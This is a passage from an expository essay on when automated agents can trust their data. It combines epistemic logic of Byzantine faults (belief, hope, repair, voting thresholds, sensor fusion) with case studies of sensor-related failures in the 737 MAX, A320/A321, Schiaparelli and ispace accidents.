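The model allows this second run as long as $f$ is at least 1, because only one agent in it is faulty. The other agents can stay idle without being faulty because the system is asynchronous, with no common clock and no limit on how slow a correct agent may be. The controller's log is the same in both runs, but in the second run the controller is faulty and nothing in its log happened. Since the controller can't tell the runs apart, it doesn't know in the first run that it is correct or that any event in its log occurred.

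The first run could be one in which no agent ever fails, so the possibility of a fault is enough to keep every agent from knowing this. Starting with all agents correct doesn't help, because a controller can't tell the first moment from a slightly later one, when a fault may already have happened. If the model allows two faults, the controller can't know that a neighbour is correct either, because one of the idle neighbours in the second run may be faulty.

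The theorem requires the strong premise that a fault can put any entry in the log. If controllers could only crash, every logged reading would be real, and the controller would know that it had occurred. Van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbelievably Complex* that one branch of this research, which builds states of the whole system from the agents' local states, has mainly studied agents that crash. They hold that a realistic treatment of arbitrary faults in that branch requires a notion of belief. So if a designer can exclude false entries, the controller regains some knowledge, but on the grower's cold morning the thermometer was still running and falsely showed 30.

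The theorem also gives no probability for the second run. A grower who works with degrees of confidence can put it at one in a billion and carry on. The theorem is a serious obstacle only for someone who wants a guarantee that holds in every possible run.

### Belief and hope

Suppose a designer wants the controllers to open the vents only if the temperature has passed 25°C. By Moses's principle, an agent can always obey such a rule only if it knows, when it acts, that the condition holds. No controller can know that the temperature has passed 25°C, so the vents would never open.

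The way out is to demand less. Kuznets and colleagues use a belief operator that follows Moses and Shoham's pattern of knowledge under an assumption:

$$B_i\,p := K_i(\text{correct}_i \to p)$$

Agent $i$ believes $p$ if it knows that $p$ is true provided $i$ itself is correct. A controller with 30°C in its log believes that it took a real reading of 30°C, because it did so in every run where it has this log and is correct. Such a belief can be false only if the agent is faulty, and designers normally state requirements only for correct agents, since nobody can make a faulty one obey. *Communication Modalities* therefore recommends triggering an action on "if I am correct, then $p$" instead of on $p$. Correct agents then act exactly as they would if they could know $p$.

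This belief has the same form as Jiang and Naumov's, with the agent's own sensors and memory as the trusted data. Other agents are not on the list. When a neighbour reports frost, the controller therefore needs some way to express what it has learned, and this is where hope comes in:

$$H_j\,p := \text{correct}_j \to B_j\,p$$

Suppose agent $j$ is supposed to send the message "$p$" only when it believes $p$. If $j$ is correct, it believed $p$ when it sent the message, but if $j$ is faulty, it might have sent the message for any reason or none. The message therefore means only that if $j$ is correct, $j$ believes $p$. This is written $H_j\,p$ and called "hope", a slightly misleading name because a faulty agent counts as hoping everything.

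The message doesn't necessarily show what $j$ believes. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) explain that if $j$'s perceptions are false, the receiver doesn't know what they are, and so can't work out what $j$ would conclude from them. Hope avoids this problem because it implies nothing about an agent whose perceptions are false. It is also convenient for stating requirements, because "every agent hopes $p$" is true exactly when every correct agent believes $p$.

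The receiver might have imagined the message, so strictly it only believes that $j$ hopes $p$. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, ask when an agent can move from this to believing $p$ itself. They restrict the question to facts that stay true once they are true, such as "there was a frost last night". "It is freezing" doesn't qualify, since it may be false by the time the message arrives.

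### Better clocks, and faults an agent can detect

The brain-in-a-vat construction relies on idle neighbours, so a common clock looks like a remedy. In a lock-step system, all correct agents act at the same moments, and every message reaches all agents in the round it is sent. A controller that has heard from its neighbours in a hundred successive rounds would seem to have good evidence that they exist.

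Schlögl and colleagues proved that the controller still can't know that its data are trustworthy. Clock ticks are log entries like any others, and they can be fake. In the second run the common clock hasn't ticked yet, so the neighbours have had no occasion to act. The original construction left the controller's own faulty actions real, and with perfect communication a message sent in error would have reached the neighbours and disturbed them. Schlögl and colleagues therefore made those actions imaginary as well.

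Perfect clocks help agents detect faults in others. In a lock-step system, every correct agent sends a message to every other agent in each round. If a controller's log has no message from its neighbour in some round, the neighbour is faulty, provided that the controller is correct. Schlögl and colleagues prove that in some lock-step protocols an agent can reach hope, though not knowledge, that another agent is faulty. Without a clock, a missing message doesn't prove that the sender is faulty, but Schlögl and Schmid give a method by which an agent can still form the belief that another agent is faulty. The method uses messages that no correct agent would send, together with warnings from enough other agents.

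An agent can sometimes tell from its log that it is faulty. Suppose a controller's program opens the vents only after a reading above 25°C, but its log shows a reading of 18°C and then the vents opening. Either the controller opened them against its program or the log is false, and both are faults. The agent can't tell from its log that it is correct, because a faulty agent can also have a log that is consistent with its program.

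This kind of self-examination would not have saved the seedlings, because the grower's records on the cold morning were exactly what they would have been on a warm one.

### Repair

An agent that knows it is faulty can ask for repair. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) extends the logic of knowledge and hope with operations that change which agents are correct. In earlier versions of the logic, a faulty agent stayed faulty permanently.

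In the extended logic, an agent can come to know that it is correct. For example, a controller may have the same log in two worlds and be unable to tell which one it is in. It is correct in the first world and faulty in the second, where a supervising unit knows about the fault. The supervisor repairs the controller if it knows that the controller is faulty, and otherwise leaves it alone. Afterwards the controller is correct in both worlds, so it knows that it is correct. In the first world it learns this even though the supervisor did not repair it.

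This doesn't refute the brain-in-a-vat theorem, because the model assumes that the supervisor is right about the fault and that the repair works. van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that in a Byzantine system, one agent usually can't know that another is faulty. Real systems sometimes use a central unit built from very reliable technology, and engineers then have to trust that unit. Alternatively, an agent can repair itself when it knows of its own fault, or others can repair it because they believe it is faulty.

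The examples also show the harm in requiring certainty. One rule, intended to make the system fail safely, repairs an agent that knows it is faulty and shuts down every other agent. But an agent can only know what is true, so a correct agent never knows that it is faulty, and the rule shuts down every correct agent.

A repaired controller may still have a false log. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe systems that replace an agent's record with a version chosen by majority vote among the other agents. The vote helps only if enough voters are correct.

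### How many sources are enough

When at most $f$ agents are faulty, $f+1$ direct and identical reports establish a fact. *Communication Modalities* derives this in the logic of knowledge and hope, with the limit on faults as an explicit premise:

1. Each of $f+1$ different agents has reported $p$, so each of them hopes $p$.
2. At most $f$ agents are faulty, so at least one of these $f+1$ is correct.
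3. A correct agent that hopes $p$ believes $p$, and a correct agent's beliefs are true. So $p$ is true.

If an agent receives only $f$ reports, all of them could be the same lie from faulty agents. The agent needs fewer reports if it has already identified some of the faulty agents. As Fruzsa and colleagues remark, an agent that has identified all $f$ faulty agents can rely on a single report from anyone else. Even then, it has belief rather than knowledge, because it may have imagined the reports.

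Agreement among $f+1$ reports may not be enough when the reports are indirect. In an example from Kuznets and colleagues, two investigators each report to their chief through three aides, and at most two people in the organisation are dishonest. Four of the six reports the chief receives agree, which is more than $f+1$, but the chief can't yet rely on them because two dishonest investigators could have sent false reports through honest aides. The chief needs a set of routes such that, whichever two people are dishonest, at least one route from a real witness avoids them both. Even this isn't always enough, because what the chief can conclude also depends on what the aides would have done if they had received different reports.

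The rule for $f+1$ reports applies when the reports agree, but thermometers seldom agree exactly, and a faulty one may show any number. If the grower has $2f+1$ readings and at most $f$ are faulty, she can take the median, the middle reading when they are put in order. The median always lies within the range of the correct readings. If it were higher than all of them, then it and the $f$ readings above it would be faulty, making $f+1$ faults. The same argument shows that it can't be lower than all of them.

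Suppose two working thermometers show 20 and 21 and a third is broken. If the third shows 90, the median is 21. If it shows 20.4, the median is 20.4, which comes from the broken thermometer but is harmless. With only two thermometers, a working one at 20 and a broken one at 90, the median is 55, far from the correct reading.

### Why agreement takes more agents

Taking the median protects one person who reads all the thermometers. Controllers that must act together face a further problem, because a faulty agent can tell each of them something different. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which gave Byzantine faults their name. They showed that agreement despite $f$ faulty agents requires at least $3f+1$ agents in total when messages arrive reliably and on time but are unsigned.

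Three agents can't cope with one fault. Suppose controller A reads the temperature and tells B and C whether it is hot. B and C must do the same thing if both are correct, and must follow A's report if A is correct. B hears "hot" from A, but C tells B that it heard "cold".

| Faulty agent | B hears from A | C says that A reported | What B has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | hot | cold | open the vents, because A is correct |
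| A | hot | cold | the same as C |

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to open the vents in both. By the same reasoning, C has to keep its vents shut whenever it receives "cold" from A and "hot" from B. When A is faulty, B therefore opens its vents and C doesn't, although neither of them is faulty. The argument extends to $3f$ agents with $f$ faults, because each of the three controllers could simulate $f$ agents.

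A fourth controller, D, solves the problem when only one controller is faulty. B, C and D each pass on to the others what A sent them, and each acts on the majority of its three reports. If A is correct and D misreports what A sent, B still has two true reports, one from A and one from C. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all correct and have the same three reports, so they all do the same thing.

These numbers depend on the setting. If A signs its messages and nobody can forge the signature, C can't misquote A, and B and C can prove to each other that A sent contradictory reports. Three agents are then enough. Schlögl and Schmid note that when agents can only crash, agreement is possible as long as there are more than $f$ agents in all. But if messages can be arbitrarily late, a single fault can make agreement impossible, however many agents take part.

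Fruzsa and colleagues found a similar gap in a looser task that needs no common clock. In this task, if any correct controller sounds a frost alarm, all correct ones must eventually sound it, and none may sound it unless a correct one has detected frost. Suppose there are three controllers and at most one is faulty. The first two detect frost and tell everyone. The third is faulty and detects no frost, but tells the second that it did.

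The second controller now has three reports of frost, counting its own. It knows that every correct controller will eventually have at least two, which is enough to believe there is frost. If it acts on this, it sounds the alarm. The first controller has only two reports, its own and the second's. It can't rule out that the second is faulty and never told the third, which would then have heard from only one source. So the first controller stays silent, although both correct controllers saw the frost.

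Having $3f+1$ agents closes the gap if all correct agents must also sound the alarm once $2f+1$ agents have learned of the frost. At least $2f+1$ of the agents are correct, so if all the correct ones eventually believe that there was frost, they will all sound the alarm.

### Combining intervals and resisting attacks

A thermometer's maker usually states a margin of error, so a reading is an interval. Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) shows how to combine such intervals. A sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least $n-f$ of the intervals. The method therefore takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least $n-f$ intervals.

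Suppose four thermometers give the intervals 26–28, 27–29, 26.5–28.5 and 18–20, and at most one is faulty. The temperature must lie in at least three of these intervals, so it is between 27 and 28. The grower can conclude that it is hot and, in this case, that the fourth thermometer is faulty.

The combined range is useful only if a faulty sensor can't stretch it too far. Its lowest and highest values each lie in at least $n-f$ intervals, so at least $n-2f$ intervals contain both. If $n$ is at least $2f+1$, at least one interval contains both values, and the combined range is no wider than that interval. But the interval could come from a faulty sensor that reports a huge margin of error. If $n$ is at least $3f+1$, at least $f+1$ intervals contain both values. At least one of these must come from a correct sensor, so the combined range is no wider than that sensor's interval.

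Sensors often measure different things, and someone may be tampering with them on purpose. Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi studied this case in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). In their basic model,

$$x(k+1)=A\,x(k), \qquad y(k)=C\,x(k)+e(k)$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state of the system at step $k$, such as the temperatures of the air and the soil, and $A$ describes how it changes. The readings are $y(k)$, and $C$ describes how they depend on the state. The attacker adds $e(k)$, which can take any value for the $q$ sensors under attack and is zero for the rest. The attacker targets the same sensors at every step.

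An agent can recover the starting state despite any attack on $q$ sensors if and only if every two different starting states would make at least $2q+1$ sensors read differently at some point. To see why $2q$ isn't enough, suppose that only $2q$ sensors would distinguish state $a$ from state $b$. If the true state is $a$, the attacker can make $q$ of them read as they would in $b$. If the true state is $b$, the attacker can make the other $q$ read as they would in $a$. The readings are the same either way, so no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

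Recovery is therefore impossible if the attacker controls half the sensors or more. It can also be impossible when the attacker controls fewer, if only a few sensors respond to the quantity being estimated. For example, a greenhouse might have ten sensors in the air and two in the soil. If the soil never affects the air, only the two soil sensors show a difference in soil temperature, and an attacker who controls one of them can hide the true value. If warm soil slowly heats the air, the air sensors eventually show the difference too, so waiting provides the missing redundancy. This analysis assumes that the engineers have the right $A$ and $C$.

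### Trusting a limit on faults

With each of these methods, the grower doesn't have to trust any particular thermometer, but she does have to trust that no more than $f$ of them are faulty. That assumption isn't always safer. Suppose it is cold outside and she has three thermometers, of which only the first works and the other two are stuck at 30. The median is 30, so she would carry her seedlings out into the cold, even though she would have got the right temperature by trusting the first thermometer alone.

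Jiang and Naumov's logic can't express the new assumption directly, because it requires every variable in the trusted set to be trustworthy. But the median can itself be a data variable, and it is trustworthy whenever enough of the thermometers are. The grower's belief that it is hot then depends on trusting the median and, as before, is guaranteed to be true only if the trusted data are trustworthy.

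Data can show that an assumed limit on the number of faulty sources is too low. Suppose a grower assumes that at most one of her four thermometers is faulty. If two give the interval 26–28 and two give 18–20, no temperature lies in three of the intervals, so at least two thermometers are faulty and her assumption is wrong.

But data can't show that the limit is right. If all four thermometers read 30, they may all be working, or they may all have broken in the same way, and the readings would be identical. A shared cause can make all four fail this way in practice. Adding a fifth thermometer doesn't help, since it may have broken in the same way too. The controllers can't settle the question by discussing it either, because their messages are only more data of the same kind.

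*Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) discusses a kind of knowledge that is relative to there being at most $f$ faults. It obeys the same laws as hope, so what an agent knows in this sense can be false. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that once more than $f$ agents fail, a system that relies on outvoting its faulty members can typically guarantee nothing. They propose repairing agents before the limit is reached. If $f+1$ agents believe that a certain agent is faulty, and at most $f$ agents are faulty in all, then it really is faulty, and repairing it leaves at most $f-1$ faulty agents. But if more than $f$ agents are faulty, $f+1$ of them can accuse a correct agent, and the rule then sends the wrong agent for repair.

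### Support from outside the data

The grower can't confirm the limit on faults by looking at the displays, but she can find other grounds for it. She can put each thermometer in melting ice, where a working one shows 0°C. This test doesn't depend on any other thermometer, and in world w2, where the broken thermometer shows 30 whatever the weather, it would expose the fault at once. She can also open the cases and look for damp or flat batteries. And she can buy thermometers from different makers and hang them in different places, so that no single cause is likely to break them all.

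The result of the ice test is also a log entry that could be false, so no test gives the grower knowledge in the strict sense of the brain-in-a-vat theorem. But the test rules out worlds that she couldn't rule out before, as long as she trusts her eyes and the melting point of ice. She has much better reason to trust these than a thermometer she has never tested.

The more practical weakness of outside support is that it goes out of date. A thermometer that passed the ice test in March may break in April, and the results of the self-tests that van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe can likewise go out of date between runs. Calibration at 0°C also doesn't show that a thermometer is accurate at 30°C. Separating the thermometers protects them only against the shared causes of failure that the grower has thought of. If they hang on different walls but share a power supply, a single failure there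 can still break the limit.

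## What recorded sensor failures show

When an agent acts, it usually can't tell whether its data are trustworthy, but investigators often can afterwards. They have the recorded readings and time to test the instruments, so they can compare what a sensor showed with what was true. They can then ask what the software or crew concluded from the reading, and whether that conclusion was right given the information available.

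In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the assumption that failed was that a source works. In the loss of an Airbus A320 in 2008, it was that several sources fail independently. In a failed Mars landing, it was that a reading lies within the range its instrument can measure, and in a failed Moon landing, it was that the rule for choosing between conflicting data is sound.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

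An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowers the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing designed MCAS to act when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand.

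On 28 October 2018, engineers replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement had an error of 21°, which the installation test missed, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT). The next morning, the aircraft crashed into the sea eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

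At one point in the flight, the left sensor showed 18° and the right one −3°. The wings were not close to a stall, but MCAS used the left sensor's value. It lowered the nose more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes, and the captain repeatedly moved the stabilizer back. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabilizer setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than 50 seconds. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

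If the angle of attack had really been as high as the sensor indicated, lowering the nose would have been sensible, so MCAS did roughly what its designers intended, given its input.

The crew could see that something was wrong because the captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the first officer asked air traffic control for their altitude, the answer was 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 feet and his own showed 1,040. He later read through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. This was a reasonable response to the displays, but it did nothing about the stabilizer, which KNKT found the crew never identified as the problem. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, so the pilots were unaware of something the aircraft could do, and they could not have learned about it from correct airspeed data.

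On the previous flight, another crew had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated MCAS activations. They stopped the activations by cutting off the stabilizer's electric trim, without needing to find out which sensor was wrong, and landed safely in Jakarta. But in their report afterwards, they left out both the cut-off and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall and had been active throughout the flight. They also couldn't report that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because no alert for this was available.

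KNKT made 89 findings and named no single cause (Bellamy, 2019). The contributing factors included the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilots' reporting and training, the design of MCAS, and poor oversight of its certification. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* also reports KNKT's finding that MCAS was vulnerable to errors from the single sensor it relied on. Boeing had assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

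A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, again after a false angle-of-attack reading, though the physical cause seems to have been different. A text headed *Official Report*, which a user posted on a pilots' forum, attributes the false reading to an object, most likely a bird, that hit the left sensor and broke off its vane. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the false value also reached the automatic throttle, which then failed to reduce the engines from takeoff thrust.

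If that account is right, better calibration could have prevented the first accident but not the second. Comparing the two sensors could have revealed both faults. Identifying the faulty sensor usually requires a third, but MCAS could have stopped moving the stabilizer whenever the two disagreed, and left the pilots to fly the aircraft.

### Two sensors stuck at the same angle

The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, so its computers can compare them and disregard one that differs from the other two. This protects against a single fault, but two sensors failed on XL Airways Germany flight 888T.

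The flight left Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems because the airline was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. Later, on the way back to Perpignan, the crew tested the automatic protections that are supposed to prevent a stall. They lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

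According to BEA findings reproduced by BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, ground staff had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and water inside them froze during the flight. To test the protections, the crew had to slow down until the angle of attack became too high. The true angle rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed the angle from level flight, so the protections could not trigger.

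The computers' handling of the third sensor is less well documented. According to a contributor to *Airbus crash/training flight*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, they rejected the one value that differed and treated the other two as working. A later incident is better evidence that this can happen. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles that day. The flight computer ignored the third sensor, which was working, because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct.

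The same kind of fault had opposite effects on the two aircraft. On flight 888T, the frozen value was too low, so the protections didn't act when the crew needed them. On the A321, it was too high. The two sensors showed 4.5°, above the 4.2° limit at the aircraft's speed, so the protection lowered the nose even though the aircraft wasn't close to stalling.

A fault message on the A321 pointed to the third sensor, which was correct. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, but that changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring it. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, control returned to normal only after the crew switched off unit 2, which was passing on one of the false values. The system then no longer had enough accepted sources to run the protection, so it switched to a simpler control mode without it.

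A majority rule like this one relies on sensors failing independently, but water can freeze in two sensors on the same flight and leave both at nearly the same angle. More precise sensors would not have helped. The designers needed to consider what the sensors had in common, including being washed by the same people.

Testing a protection can show whether it is trustworthy, but the crew of flight 888T made the separate mistake of running a test that was safe only if the protection worked. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that they ran it at a relatively low altitude and didn't know that ice had blocked the sensors. A higher altitude would have given them more room to recover. BEA also listed their lack of training and experience in flights of this kind as a contributing factor.

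The forum contributor also says that airliner designers suppress messages pilots are unlikely to need, and that losing one of three sensors matters little if the aircraft will probably never come near a stall. That reasoning might have been sound for ordinary flights but wrong for this one, because the crew intended to approach a stall.

### A working sensor outside its range

In 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) sent a test lander called Schiaparelli to Mars. It had a gyroscope to measure how fast it was turning and a radar to measure its distance from the ground. No sensor broke, but these instruments led the software to calculate that the lander was below the surface of Mars, as *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry, explains (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

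The software found the lander's attitude, the direction in which it was pointing, by adding up its rotation over time:

$$\theta(t)=\theta(0)+\int_0^t \omega(s)\,ds$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical and $\omega$ is the rate of turning. It then calculated the altitude $h$ from the radar's distance $r$ along the lander's axis:

$$h=r\cos\theta$$

On 19 October 2016, the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than the gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope set a flag showing that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second.

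The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for much longer. If the maximum rate were, say, 200° per second, the software would have added 3° to the attitude in 15 milliseconds, which would have done little harm. In just over 0.8 seconds it would have added 165°, which is about the size of the actual error. The lander was soon hanging almost straight down under its parachute, but its software calculated that it was nearly upside down.

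The radar worked correctly, but the altitude formula combined its distance reading with the false attitude. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so at a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres the formula gives about −3.6 kilometres.

The software had, in effect, a runtime monitor that compared the radar's measurements with those based on the gyroscope, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The lander was programmed to use the radar anyway, because a landing was impossible without it. The engineers had considered faults only in the radar, so no rule checked whether the attitude was false, and the fallback used the false value.

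The software next released the parachute, because the calculated altitude was below the limit for doing so. It started the thrusters, then switched them off after three seconds instead of the planned 30 that ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives. The rule for switching them off depended on the lander's energy, which per kilogram is

$$\frac{E}{m}=gh+\frac{v^2}{2}$$

where $g$ is Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, and $v$ is the vertical speed. Low energy was supposed to mean that the lander was close to the ground and moving slowly. With an altitude of −3.6 kilometres, the first term is so negative that the lander would have had to fall at over 160 metres per second just to bring the total back to zero. It fell freely from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150.

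Releasing the parachute and stopping the thrusters would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground, but the software had enough information to reject an altitude of 3.6 kilometres below the surface. The inquiry recommended simple checks that the altitude isn't negative, that it doesn't fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, and that the lander doesn't accelerate downwards faster than gravity pulls it. The radar echo was also evidence against the calculated attitude, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky.

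The inquiry tested the gyroscope for a fault and found none. The accelerometer data indicated much the same rotation as the gyroscope had measured. The inquiry instead blamed the project's design and management. ESA's simulations had underestimated how violently the parachute would swing the lander, although one run before the flight had produced a rate above 150° per second. NASA's more detailed model produced many cases beyond the gyroscope's limit. Nobody had measured how long the flag stayed up when they accepted the gyroscope from its supplier, and nobody tested after delivery how the gyroscope behaved at its limit.

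The same inquiry found that the flight software did what its specification required. It even reproduced a mistake in the specification about the direction of the turn, though this did not affect the outcome. Checking the software against the specification more thoroughly would therefore not have saved the lander.

### A correct altitude that the software rejected

Schiaparelli's software kept a false value after its data conflicted, while the software on the first lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace discarded a correct value.

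The ispace lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to the company's analysis, published a month later (ispace, 2023), the lander's measured altitude rose sharply as it passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and confirms that the laser rangefinder measured the change correctly.

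The rangefinder's new reading differed from the software's own altitude estimate by more than the designers had allowed for. A filter treated the difference as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The designers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed.

The lander was upright and had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but it was about five kilometres above the ground when its own estimate placed it at the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

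Slowing down near an estimated altitude of zero was the right action for that estimate, and blocking the rangefinder followed the designers' rule. The rule was at fault because it treated a sudden change in measured altitude as a sensor fault, when the height of the ground can also change suddenly. The error was also hard to recover from because, once the estimate was several kilometres wrong, every later reading from a working rangefinder would disagree with it.

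The designers could have known about the cliff. ispace changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route. The company blamed the software and this gap in testing, and reported no fault in the rangefinder.

The two landers had opposite rules for handling a conflict between a sensor and the software's estimate. Schiaparelli's software resumed using the radar regardless of the comparison's result, while ispace's stopped using the rangefinder. Schiaparelli's rule might have saved the ispace lander by restoring accurate altitude data, but it would be dangerous on a lander whose rangefinder really had failed. Neither rule works in general, so the software has to account for which faults could have caused the particular disagreement.

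### Sensor faults and design faults

The table lists the value that mattered most in each case. "Trusted" means the system relied on the value, even if the people on board doubted it.

| Case | Value | What the system did with it | Trustworthy? | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | left angle-of-attack reading | trusted it | no | working source |
| Flight 888T, 2008 | matching angles from sensors 1 and 2 | trusted them | no | independent failures |
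| A321, 2014 | angle from sensor 3 | rejected it | yes | independent failures |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | attitude calculated from the gyroscope | trusted it | no | range of validity |
| ispace lander, 2023 | altitude from the rangefinder | rejected it | yes | rule for deciding what to trust |

Sensors failed physically on the airliners but not on the landers. Schiaparelli's gyroscope worked as designed, and the ispace lander's rangefinder gave a correct reading.

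The last column is a simplification. The Lion Air sensor was wrong because it was badly calibrated, but the design of MCAS let that one sensor trigger repeated commands to lower the nose. Schiaparelli's gyroscope was outside its range, but the lander also had a poor rule for deciding what to trust. Inquiries tend to list several causes because removing any one of them might have prevented the accident.

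A sensor that reports its own limits can help if the software uses the report properly. Schiaparelli's gyroscope raised a flag, but the software responded by substituting a worse value. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* describes a case on 7 October 2008 in which one of an Airbus A330's three air data units sent out false values, including frequent spikes in the angle of attack, without marking them as invalid. A flag is also data, so a missing flag is evidence of a good reading only when the flag itself can be trusted.

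### What the cases imply for the four views

These accidents are consistent with Jiang and Naumov's guarantee that a plan works if the trusted data are trustworthy and the model is right, because each system relied on something false. Even the ispace lander, which rejected a correct reading, then had to rely on its own false estimate of the altitude.

Their logic leaves open how an agent should change what it trusts when its data conflict, and the cases show how much depends on this. The A321's computers had to choose between a pair of sensors and a third. Schiaparelli's software had to choose between the radar and the attitude, or reject both, and ispace's had to choose between a rangefinder and an estimate. Each had a correct value available, but its rule gave the wrong result. MCAS had no rule for resolving conflicts because it never read the second sensor.

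People who think a plan should rest on knowledge can cite the 737 MAX. Under a strict knowledge requirement, MCAS would not have moved the stabilizer based on a single reading that a faulty sensor could also produce. The crew on the previous flight also chose an action that didn't depend on knowing which sensor was right when they cut off the electric trim.

The same requirement would have been useless to the landers, because requiring knowledge is practical only when some action is safe whichever reading is wrong. A grower who doesn't know whether it is hot can leave her seedlings indoors, and if she has distrusted good data, they lose only a day of sun. A spacecraft falling towards Mars can't wait for certainty about its altitude, and each of its options, including doing nothing, is dangerous if some reading is false. ispace lost its lander because the lander rejected good data.

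Much of Schiaparelli's software would meet Fisher and colleagues' standard, that an agent should choose correctly given its beliefs. Its decisions to drop the parachute and stop the thrusters were appropriate for a lander on the ground. The error lay in how the software formed its beliefs. But it would be strange to find no fault with the system as a whole, because the inquiry thought Schiaparelli could potentially have landed with the resources it had on board. For example, the radar could have helped determine which way the lander was pointing. Schiaparelli would therefore probably fail Rakow's stricter test, which compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved from its observations.

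By this standard, the Lion Air pilots deserve less criticism than the people who designed the aircraft. The pilots had a false stall warning and conflicting displays, and nobody had told them about MCAS. They could have done better, as the previous crew did, but the designers had made the right choice hard to find.

Degrees of confidence are most useful in the ispace case. Suppose a fault makes the rangefinder show a three-kilometre jump on 1 descent in 1,000. If the designers think terrain causes such a jump on only 1 descent in 100,000, a fault is 100 times more likely than a cliff, and the software should reject the reading. But if they know the route crosses a cliff of that height, a working rangefinder is almost certain to show the jump. The chance of a fault is then only about 1 in 1,000, and the software should accept the same reading. The calculation gives the right answer only if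 the model includes the cliff.

A computer that used probabilities instead of a majority rule would still have accepted the readings from the two frozen sensors if its designers had not modeled the possibility that ice could freeze both at once.

### Why accidents can't show how often trust is well placed

A single accident can prove that a kind of failure is possible. The A321 incident, for example, showed that two sensors can agree and both be wrong. But accidents are of almost no use for estimating how often such failures happen, because investigators have no reason to write long reports on flights whose sensors worked.

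The ispace crash alone can't settle whether a filter like the one involved should be kept. Suppose that such a filter saves five landers in every thousand by rejecting bad readings, and destroys one by rejecting a good reading. Anyone who read only the accident reports would see the one failure and might remove the filter, which would lead to more crashes. The real figures could just as easily justify removing it.

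Successful flights can also hide faults, so a safe landing is weak evidence that the data behind it were trustworthy. The Schiaparelli inquiry concluded that if the gyroscope's flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have touched down safely, and the other root causes, such as the poor model of the parachute, would probably have gone unnoticed. The Lion Air crew who landed safely in Jakarta omitted from their report two of the facts that would have been most useful to the next crew.

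A list of known failures is of limited use without a record of normal operation, because a count of failures doesn't show how often they occur. The ATSB counted three occurrences of the fault in the A330's data unit. Three failures would be alarming over a thousand hours of flight, but much less so over a hundred million.

We also can't tell from these accidents which assumption fails most often. They were chosen for variety, so they include about as many rare faults as common ones. To estimate the real proportions, engineers would need records from ordinary flights of how often sensors disagreed and which one was right. They would also need to test sensors that agreed, because two sensors frozen at the same angle would not disagree.
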